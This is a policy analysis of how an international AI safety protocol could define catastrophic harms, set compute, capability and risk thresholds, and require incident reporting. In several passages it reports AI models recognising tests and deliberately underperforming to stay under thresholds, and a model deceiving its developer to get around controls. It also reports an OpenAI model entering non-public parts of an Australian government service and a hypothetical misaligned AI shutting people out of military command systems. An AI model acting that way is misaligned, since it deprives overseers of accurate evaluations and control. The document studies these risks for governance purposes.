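The European Union's AI Act lists more kinds of harm and sets no casualty threshold. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

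The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties on these risks. The experts who led the drafting, in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describe the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, a developer that follows the Code must always assess four risks:

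- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power, and threats to economic security, democratic processes and privacy.

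The Code avoids the problem with human oversight in California's law because it treats a model as a cyber risk if the model makes large attacks much easier or more damaging, whether or not a person directs the model. Its definition of loss of control doesn't require casualties, so developers must consider the danger before anyone has died. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. In a treaty, that would let companies in different countries reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models.

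Official and industry rules elsewhere seem to be moving towards a similar short list. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), compares the AI Act with Chinese standards, a Shanghai laboratory's testing rules and those of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. It finds that they share the view that models should be tested for four specific dangers before release. This suggests that governments might agree fairly easily on which kinds of harm count, but could find it harder to agree on how large a harm must be to count.

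### Six hard cases

The table applies the California law as enacted, the EU Code as published in July 2025, and CIGI's proposed protocol to six cases. CIGI's text is only an outline, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Case | California | EU Code | CIGI's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds critical flaws in PHP | Covered only if a model could use them by itself to cause harm on the required scale | Developers must assess this ability | The ability is covered, but the harm in October was too small |
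| A faulty AI-assisted report nearly leads to a ship boarding | Not covered | Not one of the four main risks | Probably not covered |
| Mass persuasion | Not covered | Developers must assess it | Covered only if someone uses it to cause large-scale violence |
| Mass job loss | Not covered | Developers may identify it as a further risk | Not covered |
| A government uses AI to entrench itself | Not covered | Developers may identify it as a further risk | Not covered |
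| A state's own cyberattacks | Lawful US federal operations are exempt | Developers must assess the ability | Covered if the harm is large enough |

By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of two serious flaws in PHP came up in a 2024 security audit. PHP's developers couldn't agree on a fix, partly because nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. In 2026, researchers scanned PHP with AI tools, and the security firm Calif reported both flaws on August 11. OpenAI and two other security firms also found them. The PHP Foundation released the fixes on October 21, a day earlier than planned, because rumours had spread and Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Companies and governments took hundreds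 of websites offline that day.

Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began on October 17, days before patches were released, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group used an AI-assisted attack to take full control of 25 servers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counts 24 firewalls and reports targets in four countries. But defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026).

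Discovering the flaws shouldn't count as weaponization. The researchers were trying to get them fixed, and a treaty that treated all AI-assisted searches for flaws as dangerous would hamper people who protect websites. The attack on the government-affiliated network was the right kind of harm and crossed borders, but on the reported facts it was far too small to count. The ability to find and use such flaws should count, because attackers could do enormous damage if they found them first. A protocol should therefore define the risk by what a model could do, as the EU Code does. A protocol that applied only after large-scale harm would not have covered the PHP case in August, when there was still time to prepare.

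During the war with Iran in spring 2026, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an American intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, CNN reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' account of the CNN story, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the US command responsible for the region did not immediately comment.

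If the account is right, AI contributed to a risk of war between two nuclear powers because a chatbot made a mistake and people believed it. Nobody used the chatbot to cause harm, and it didn't escape anyone's control. Scholefield and colleagues group loss of control with ordinary unreliability as types of malfunction, but CIGI's protocol names only loss of control. California's law would exclude the case because the chatbot did nothing that the law lists, and probably also because of the exemption for federal activity. The Code recognises unreliable output as a possible source of systemic risk, but a developer would have to decide for itself that military misuse of a chatbot's answers was serious enough to assess.

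CIGI's outline introduces weaponization and loss of control with the word "include", so negotiators could add a third category for errors in military or nuclear decisions. The potential harm is as large as any on the chart, which is a good argument for adding it. But these errors would need a different remedy, because restricting the training of powerful models would do little about an analyst who trusts an ordinary chatbot. A rule that people must check AI-assisted intelligence before acting on it would be more useful, and it would fit better in an agreement between armed forces.

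The existing lists disagree most clearly about **mass persuasion**. Harmful manipulation is one of the EU Code's four main risks, and ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, lists large-scale persuasion alongside biological weapons and loss of control. California's list leaves persuasion out. CIGI's paper includes misinformation that provokes widespread violence in its description of weaponization, but assigns "super-persuasion" to a separate protocol.

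The protocol should probably cover AI influence campaigns only when they are intended to cause violence. If a group uses AI to send millions of people false, personally tailored reports of massacres in order to start a civil war, that is weaponization, and the protocol should cover it. A campaign to swing an election should be left out, however harmful, because governments differ greatly on what counts as manipulation and what counts as ordinary political speech, and some would welcome an international rule that helped them suppress their critics.

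**Mass job loss.** AI could put millions of people out of work in many countries at once, which would pass any reasonable test of size or reach. Job loss is excluded because of the kind of harm it is. A job is not property under California's definition, and unemployment seldom comes from a single incident. Under the EU Code, however, a developer might identify it as a threat to economic security. CIGI's framework puts it in a possible separate protocol on sharing the economic gains from AI. Job loss also calls for different tools, since taxes and income support would help unemployed people much more than safety-testing a model.

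Cheap surveillance and automated policing could make a government almost impossible to remove, and that harm might last longer than a pandemic. Of the harms that CIGI's safety protocol omits, this is the most troubling. But most of the victims would live under the government responsible, which would have to ratify the treaty and help enforce it. The governments most likely to use AI this way would be among the least likely to agree. If the protocol covered this harm, it could therefore lose participation it needs on biological weapons, while doing little for people living under repression. A mass killing with AI-controlled weapons would be different, because it would involve deliberately using AI to kill on a large scale.

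**A state's own cyberattacks.** CIGI's description of weaponization has no exception for governments, and it mentions "rogue states" among the possible attackers. An AI-assisted attack that shut down another country's power grid would be covered if enough people died as a result, such as hospital patients. Stealing documents from a ministry would not be covered, since spying doesn't in itself cause death, injury or destruction. California's law exempts lawful US federal operations but not foreign ones. Other states would hardly accept that in a treaty, which would have to exempt every government or none.

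### The dispute over military AI

A military exemption would make the protocol easier to sign. Governments guard their defence programs closely, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves defence out. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Most of these talks have taken place under a 1981 convention on conventional weapons, and a group of government experts has led them since 2017. The group's main question is still whether to have new rules for these weapons. If a safety protocol had to settle that question first, it might be delayed just as long.

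But exempting military AI would leave out some of the most dangerous systems. Armed forces have strong reasons to use AI quickly because they fear an enemy will act faster. Cass-Beggs and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "flash war" that escalates before people can stop it. They also describe a misaligned AI that shuts people out of military command systems. Officials warn of "catastrophic miscalculations" as the American armed forces expand their use of AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. An exemption would also be easy to exploit, because a government could move a company's forbidden training run into a defence program and continue it with the same staff and chips.

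CIGI's proposal doesn't fully settle whether the safety protocol would apply to the armed forces. Military risks would have their own protocol, which a defence ministry could read as an exemption. But the safety protocol's duty not to allow unacceptably dangerous AI has no stated exception for the armed forces, so other governments could conclude that the ministry was bound by it.

Drafters could reduce the disagreement by treating the dangers separately. The rules on loss of control should apply to every developer, including defence ministries. An army gains nothing from a system it can't shut down, and the danger to other countries is the same whoever built it. The protocol should also cover biological weapons without a military exception, because nearly all states have already renounced them in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Battlefield targeting and autonomous weapons could stay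 in the existing talks.

Some evidence suggests that major powers will accept limits on particular military uses of AI. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) notes. Their statement was not a treaty, and neither government had much reason to delegate that decision to AI.

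Cyberattacks would remain the hardest issue because many governments conduct them and want to keep doing so. A ban limited to attacks on critical infrastructure, which MIRI also suggests as a first step for the United States and China, would restrict them less than a ban on all AI-assisted operations. But states might still disagree about which infrastructure is critical, and an intruder who is only spying on a power company could later use the same access to cut off the power.

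### Harms that are happening now

Many people object that a list of catastrophes leaves out the people AI already harms. Biased software can affect who gets a job, who goes to prison and what people pay for insurance. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that at least 75 countries were using AI surveillance tools. A definition limited to large-scale death, injury or destruction would exclude all of this, however many people it affected. A treaty about possible future disasters could also take up much of diplomats' and experts' limited time.

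Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that governments can work on several agreements in parallel, and that an early safety protocol need not take precedence over other issues. They add that people can enjoy AI's benefits only if they avoid a global catastrophe. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2024) likewise predicts that many AI institutions will exist side by side, some open to all countries and others limited to small groups.

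The reply is right in principle. Bias and biological attacks call for different experts and remedies, and putting both in one treaty would probably slow work on each. There is little evidence so far that attention to catastrophes holds back agreements on present harms. The Council of Europe's convention, which deals with present harms, had not taken effect by late October 2026, even though no safety protocol was competing with it.

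That record also weakens the reply, because a parallel treaty that isn't in force doesn't help someone who has lost a job to a biased algorithm. Governments that put capacity-building first at the UN dialogue in Geneva may also doubt that their turn will come once the safety protocol is finished. Negotiators could pair the safety protocol with one on access to AI, which is already on CIGI's list. This would give those governments a reason to support both, but it would also let them hold up the safety protocol until they were satisfied with the access protocol.

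## Which AI systems the rules would apply to

A protocol needs a threshold, a measured level at which a duty begins to apply, because developers cannot tell from a list of harms whether the rules cover their next model. Drafters can base the threshold on the compute used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, or the estimated chance that it will cause a catastrophe.

| Threshold | What it measures | Who can measure it | When |
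|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer, and roughly its cloud provider | Before training starts |
| Tested capability | What the model can do on set tasks | The developer, or outsiders with enough access | During training and afterwards |
| Estimated risk | The chance of a given harm over a given period | Nobody yet, by any agreed method | After testing, and again when use or safeguards change |

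Governments care most about risk, which is the hardest of the three to measure. It depends on the model's setting as well as the model itself, so the same weights might pose little danger in a guarded laboratory but a great deal on a public website.

### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

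Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was about this size.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that the developer can do this calculation before training begins. But the treaty would have to define the terms in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using 37 billion parameters, or 6 × 10²⁵ using all 671 billion. The lower figure is correct because it reflects the operations the chips performed, but a carelessly worded treaty could result in the higher one.

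That difference would matter in Europe. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counts later fine-tuning towards the total, and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The 400-billion-parameter model's training compute is 3.6 times the European threshold but only about a third of the Californian one.

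Most proposals for international agreements set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found a range from 10²¹ FLOP, suggested by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. Some researchers would also consider the number of parameters or the training data. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler reply that parameters mostly rise with compute and are harder to monitor. They add that there is no standard way to measure data quality.

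### How a fixed figure ages

Suppose a government sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because it is worried about models trained with that much compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer can match those models three years later with 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is one twenty-seventh of the government's threshold, and it is also below the EU's figure.

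The threefold rate is close to a widely used estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. As the table shows, the range makes a large difference to how much compute a developer would need to match a model that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP.

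| Halving time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ |

Their data ended in 2023, before AI did much AI research, so the rate may be higher now. Much of the evidence on this is secret. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, confidential data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An international body that had to keep a compute threshold up to date would want this kind of information.

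A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as companies spend more on training, because ordinary models pass a figure that once picked out only the most advanced. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Officials could therefore have good reasons to raise the threshold, so that they stop regulating models that have proved harmless. They could also have good reasons to lower it to catch dangerous models that need less compute, and a single threshold cannot do both.

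### Ability that training compute leaves out

Even an up-to-date figure would miss some of what makes a model capable, because models can now improve their answers by reasoning at run time, for example by trying several approaches to a problem and checking their work before replying. A model with 400 billion parameters needs roughly 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, so a million tokens of reasoning take about 8 × 10¹⁷. That is a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model and does not count towards a training threshold, yet it could allow the model to solve a hard problem in virology.

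Distillation is a second gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, and the student picks up part of the teacher's ability. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens of these answers would take about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, 750 times less than training its 400-billion-parameter teacher. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the student's. But AI-written text is now all over the internet, so drafters would have to decide how much of it a model can be trained on before it counts as a student.

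Fine-tuning can also change a model greatly with modest additional compute. DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons at length, by training V3 further. Scher and colleagues put R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not much more than V3's. Their list of near-frontier models also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All three models are below the EU's threshold.

Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. California's approach of adding fine-tuning compute to the model's total is better, though it would still not cover a change that removed a model's safeguards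 using little compute.

### What capability tests can establish

A capability threshold would avoid these problems, at least in principle. Testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and a duty begins when the results reach a set level, regardless of how much compute the developer used or when. But the threshold depends on the quality of the tests, and in 2026 testers had trouble keeping up with the models.

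In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and made poor choices about what to focus on in a more open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR's tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's ability, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone.

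According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models score so highly that the tests no longer tell them apart. A treaty that named particular tests would therefore have the same problem as one that named a compute figure.

The replacement tests will be expensive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, the figure would be about 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks. To calibrate one task of that length, testers would have to pay several skilled people for nearly seven weeks each.

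Outside testers also depend on the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it had ten business days of access to the model and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was unpaid and approved the final text of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the draft.

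A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A model that deliberately did badly on tests could stay under a capability threshold while being more dangerous than one that crossed it.

METR's October review of that report gives the best recent indication of how far such methods can rule out danger. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's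 safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Even so, the finding is a problem for any treaty that relies on tests. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, that reassurance will weaken with each new model.

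More access did not remove the uncertainty. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive other confidential data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. That degree of certainty may be good enough for a company's internal policy, but a treaty would need a yes-or-no answer because the threshold would determine whether a government has to act.

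Common standards for the tests would help, but the EU's experience suggests that they take a long time to develop. European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for standards on high-risk AI systems. The Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

Capability tests are still useful. A dangerous result is enough to trigger a duty, but a protocol shouldn't exempt a system from further checks because it scored low.

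### One in 10,000

A risk threshold would apply the duty to the AI systems that governments most want to cover. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give the example of the limit on severe core damage at nuclear plants, which is a chance of one in 10,000 a year for each plant.

A one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per system per year adds up over many systems and years. Suppose 30 AI systems each met the limit exactly for ten years. That is 300 system-years, and if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 percent. Few governments would knowingly accept a 3 percent chance of a disaster that could kill millions.

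The nuclear limit was also meant for a smaller harm, core damage, which ruins a reactor but may leave most of the radioactive material inside the containment building. Nuclear safety advisers have recommended a limit at least ten times stricter for large releases, and an AI catastrophe could be far worse than a large release. A limit of one in a million per system per year would reduce the chance of a catastrophe over 300 system-years to about 0.03 percent. AI risks may also not be independent, because many models could share a training method with a hidden flaw and all fail in the same way.

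It is very doubtful that anyone can estimate AI risk this precisely. Nuclear engineers can divide a meltdown into steps, such as the failure of a pump and then of its backup, and they have failure records for many of the parts. They can also check their estimates against the history of commercial reactors, which have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had at least five severe meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three units at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than the limit would allow, although many of those years were at older plants.

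AI has no comparable record. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the yearly risk was below one in 10,000, regulators would need about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. With 30 systems, that would take 1,000 years, but developers replace their models within months.

Current risk assessments are far less precise than this. Between its two reports in 2026, Anthropic moved its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but neither rating gives a probability to compare with one in 10,000. In the first report, part of the company's evidence that its models couldn't automate research was a survey of how people used them. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was very low based on other evidence that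 had appeared since the model's release, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

### The case for precaution, and against it

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators act on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. Miotti and Wasil similarly argue that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who should have to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Scher and colleagues add that governments already take strict measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely than the 10 percent chance of extinction from AI that many experts estimate.

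The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, however, has long argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because acting and not acting both carry risks. For example, a model that a regulator blocks might have helped to develop a vaccine. Cass-Beggs and colleagues partly accept this argument and would let governments weigh a system's benefits, including any help it gives against pandemics or climate change.

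Cass-Beggs and colleagues also expect their rule on cautious estimates to encourage better research. It will do so only if a developer can realistically produce evidence good enough to change the result. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 and the most pessimistic reasonable estimate for a model is one in 100. The developer would have to reduce that estimate a hundredfold, but METR's reviews show that developers using current methods struggle to support even a claim that risk is "low". The developer might instead spend its research money on lobbying to have the pessimistic estimate ruled unreasonable.

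Precaution is better applied through the burden of proof than through a numerical limit on risk. A protocol could require developers to present evidence that independent reviewers find adequate, and let the reviewers refuse approval if the evidence has serious gaps. Reviewers would judge the evidence, which METR has shown outsiders can do, without relying on a probability that nobody can calculate. A numerical limit would still be useful as a goal, because governments would have to state how much danger they are prepared to accept.

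### Compute first, then tests

Each measure fails in a different way, so a protocol would do best to combine them, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does with compute and testing. Training compute gives early warning but doesn't measure danger, so it would serve as what Heim and Koessler call an "initial filter" for deciding which models to test. The test results would determine which duties apply, such as stronger security for the weights or a pause.

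The 400-billion-parameter model would exceed a filter of 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer would have to arrange tests before training began. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the developer would have lost some time and the cost of testing.

A threshold that only triggers testing can be set much lower than one that triggers a ban, because testing a harmless model is a nuisance, while prohibiting it could destroy a company's business. The supply of testers limits how low the testing threshold can go. If one team gave each of 30 models the ten business days that METR had with Mythos 5.1, it would need 300 working days, which is more than a year. Even ten days was not enough for METR to rely mainly on its own tests.

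The filter would also need other criteria for models that use little compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. A protocol could also set a lower threshold for biological models, to cover a small virus-design model that the general threshold would miss. It could also cover any model distilled from one already subject to strict duties, and let a safety institute call in a model of any size if there was good evidence that it had a dangerous ability.

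The EU's law already has some of this flexibility. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train can argue that it doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category, and the Commission can add a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. This makes the law harder to evade but gives officials more discretion. The United States and China would each want to know who those officials were before agreeing to a treaty that worked this way.

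### Who may change the figures

Somebody needs the authority to revise each threshold, and who that is largely determines how quickly the threshold becomes out of date. A company that sets its own can tighten or loosen it as quickly as it likes. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that it also dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance of safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei defends the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. The changes may have been necessary, but a government would want a threshold that the company it applies to cannot change.

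In California, only the legislature can change the threshold in the law, though a state department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, and must do so when technical progress makes it necessary. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. Over six months, the compute needed for a given ability would drop by about 40 percent if it falls threefold a year.

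Regulators with the legal power to update a threshold may not use it promptly. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission would need to catch dangerous models below the threshold.

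Miotti and Wasil propose reviewing a treaty's threshold at a meeting in Geneva at least once a year. At the threefold rate, a threshold would be three times too high a year after it was set. Heim and Koessler think revisions might be necessary as often as every couple of months, in which case the threshold would be only about 20 percent too high by the next revision. Diplomats could not meet and vote that often, so a technical body would have to make most of the changes.

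The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a useful precedent because its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt a change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change binds all parties after six months. Six months is too slow for AI, so the parties to an AI protocol would probably have to let a scientific body act before they vote.

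That would be easier to accept if the body's powers depended on the direction of the change. It could lower a compute filter immediately, within a range the parties had already agreed, because a mistake would make some developers run an unnecessary test. Raising the filter, or changing the level at which a government must halt a model, would need a vote. The United States and China would probably still insist on a veto over changes that need a vote, since these could stop their own companies' most valuable work.

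## What states and developers would report, and to whom

A threshold has no effect until somebody reports that a model has crossed it. Some reports under a protocol would be standing declarations of what a country already has, such as large data centers. Others would give advance notice of a training run or a release, and the rest would notify others of incidents.

Governments have made the most progress on incident notices. California and the European Union already require developers to report serious incidents, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about them. But when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service in June 2026, none of these arrangements clearly required anyone to tell Australia.

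### Declarations and advance notices

A standing declaration would list each data center above a certain size, with its location, its owner, and the number and type of its AI chips. It could also list completed training runs above the compute threshold. Similarly, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare any stockpiles and weapons factories within 30 days of joining, and they still declare relevant industrial activity every year. An international organisation in The Hague receives the declarations and protects the confidential parts. An AI protocol could give this job to a body like the agency in CIGI's proposal.

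Much of this information isn't very sensitive, since companies often announce how many chips they have bought. The declaration could leave out model weights, training code, customer names and site security details. Defense ministries would probably resist listing their own data centers, and might agree to declare only a total number of chips.

Other governments could use the list to work out how quickly a site could train a model. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. A data center with 100,000 of these chips could perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A developer could start and finish that run between two quarterly declarations, so a protocol would also need to require advance notice of large runs.

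A notice of a training run would give the planned compute, the site, the start date and the developer's planned tests. A notice of a release would add the test results and the safeguards. The EU already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers normally know this when they plan a run, so the Commission could be notified before or soon after training begins. In the United States, giving the government early access to a model is voluntary. MIRI's draft would require the most, since governments would have to hand over all the training code and data.

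A useful notice could contain little technical detail. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile is expected to land, but nothing about its design. It is meant to keep either side from mistaking a test for an attack.

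Even a short notice about a training run would have commercial value, because a competitor could use it to guess when the next model was due. The international body could keep the details confidential and tell other governments only that a run above the threshold was planned. That might satisfy companies, but governments would then rely on the body to judge whether the plan was worrying.

### The convention that followed Chernobyl

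The best-known treaty on incident notices came out of the Soviet government's failure to warn other countries about the Chernobyl accident. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on April 26, 1986. On the morning of April 28, instruments at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away, detected radiation from outside the plant. Swedish diplomats asked the Soviet government about it, and it admitted the accident in a short statement that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

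Governments then moved quickly. Their experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna on July 21 and finished a draft on August 15. The agency's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on September 26, five months after the explosion. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect, which it did on October 27. The negotiators could also work from voluntary guidelines on the same subject that the IAEA had published in January 1985.

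A party must give notice when an accident at a civilian or military nuclear facility, or in certain related activities, releases radioactive material or is likely to. This applies only if the material has crossed a border, or could, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The party must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and exactly where. It must promptly add other available information, such as the cause, the weather and its measures to protect people. It can mark some of this as confidential.

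The convention leaves a lot to the judgement of the state that had the accident. It sets no radiation level for "radiological safety significance" and no number of hours for "forthwith". Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, though the five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they intend to do so. The convention also has no rules on who pays for the damage, because these would have taken much longer to negotiate.

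That discretion would be a bigger weakness in an AI treaty. Instruments in other countries detect fallout, so a government that hides a large nuclear accident will probably be found out within days. But an AI system can enter a foreign network without anyone there noticing, and the only people who know may have a reason to keep quiet.

### Deadlines in California and the EU

A government can't warn others about an incident that a company hasn't reported. California's law on frontier models and the EU's Code of Practice both set deadlines for developers to report incidents, but they differ considerably in which incidents they cover.

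| Event | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger of death or serious injury from a reportable incident | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if the harm meets the state's definition of catastrophic risk | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 15 days, if unauthorised access to the weights leads to death or injury | 5 days |
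| A person's death | 15 days, if it results from loss of control, unauthorised access to the weights or a catastrophic risk | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, for some of these harms | 15 days |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No separate deadline |

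In California, the developer reports incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an immediate danger to life, it must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must give the date of the incident, a short description in plain language, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year. The office can pass a report to the federal government, but the law does not set up a way to share it with a foreign government.

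In the EU, developers report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. After the first report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. EU officials must protect trade secrets. They can share confidential information with regulators in other countries if there is a confidentiality agreement.

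The EU's list is better suited to a protocol because it includes serious cyber breaches in which nobody is hurt. California's list has one valuable addition, incidents in which a model deceives its own developer, which could be an early sign of loss of control. Even the EU's two-day deadline may seem slow to a government under attack. Chinese rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report larger incidents and most other network operators four hours. But those rules mainly cover incidents on an organisation's own network, and an AI developer may need longer to find out what its model did on someone else's network.

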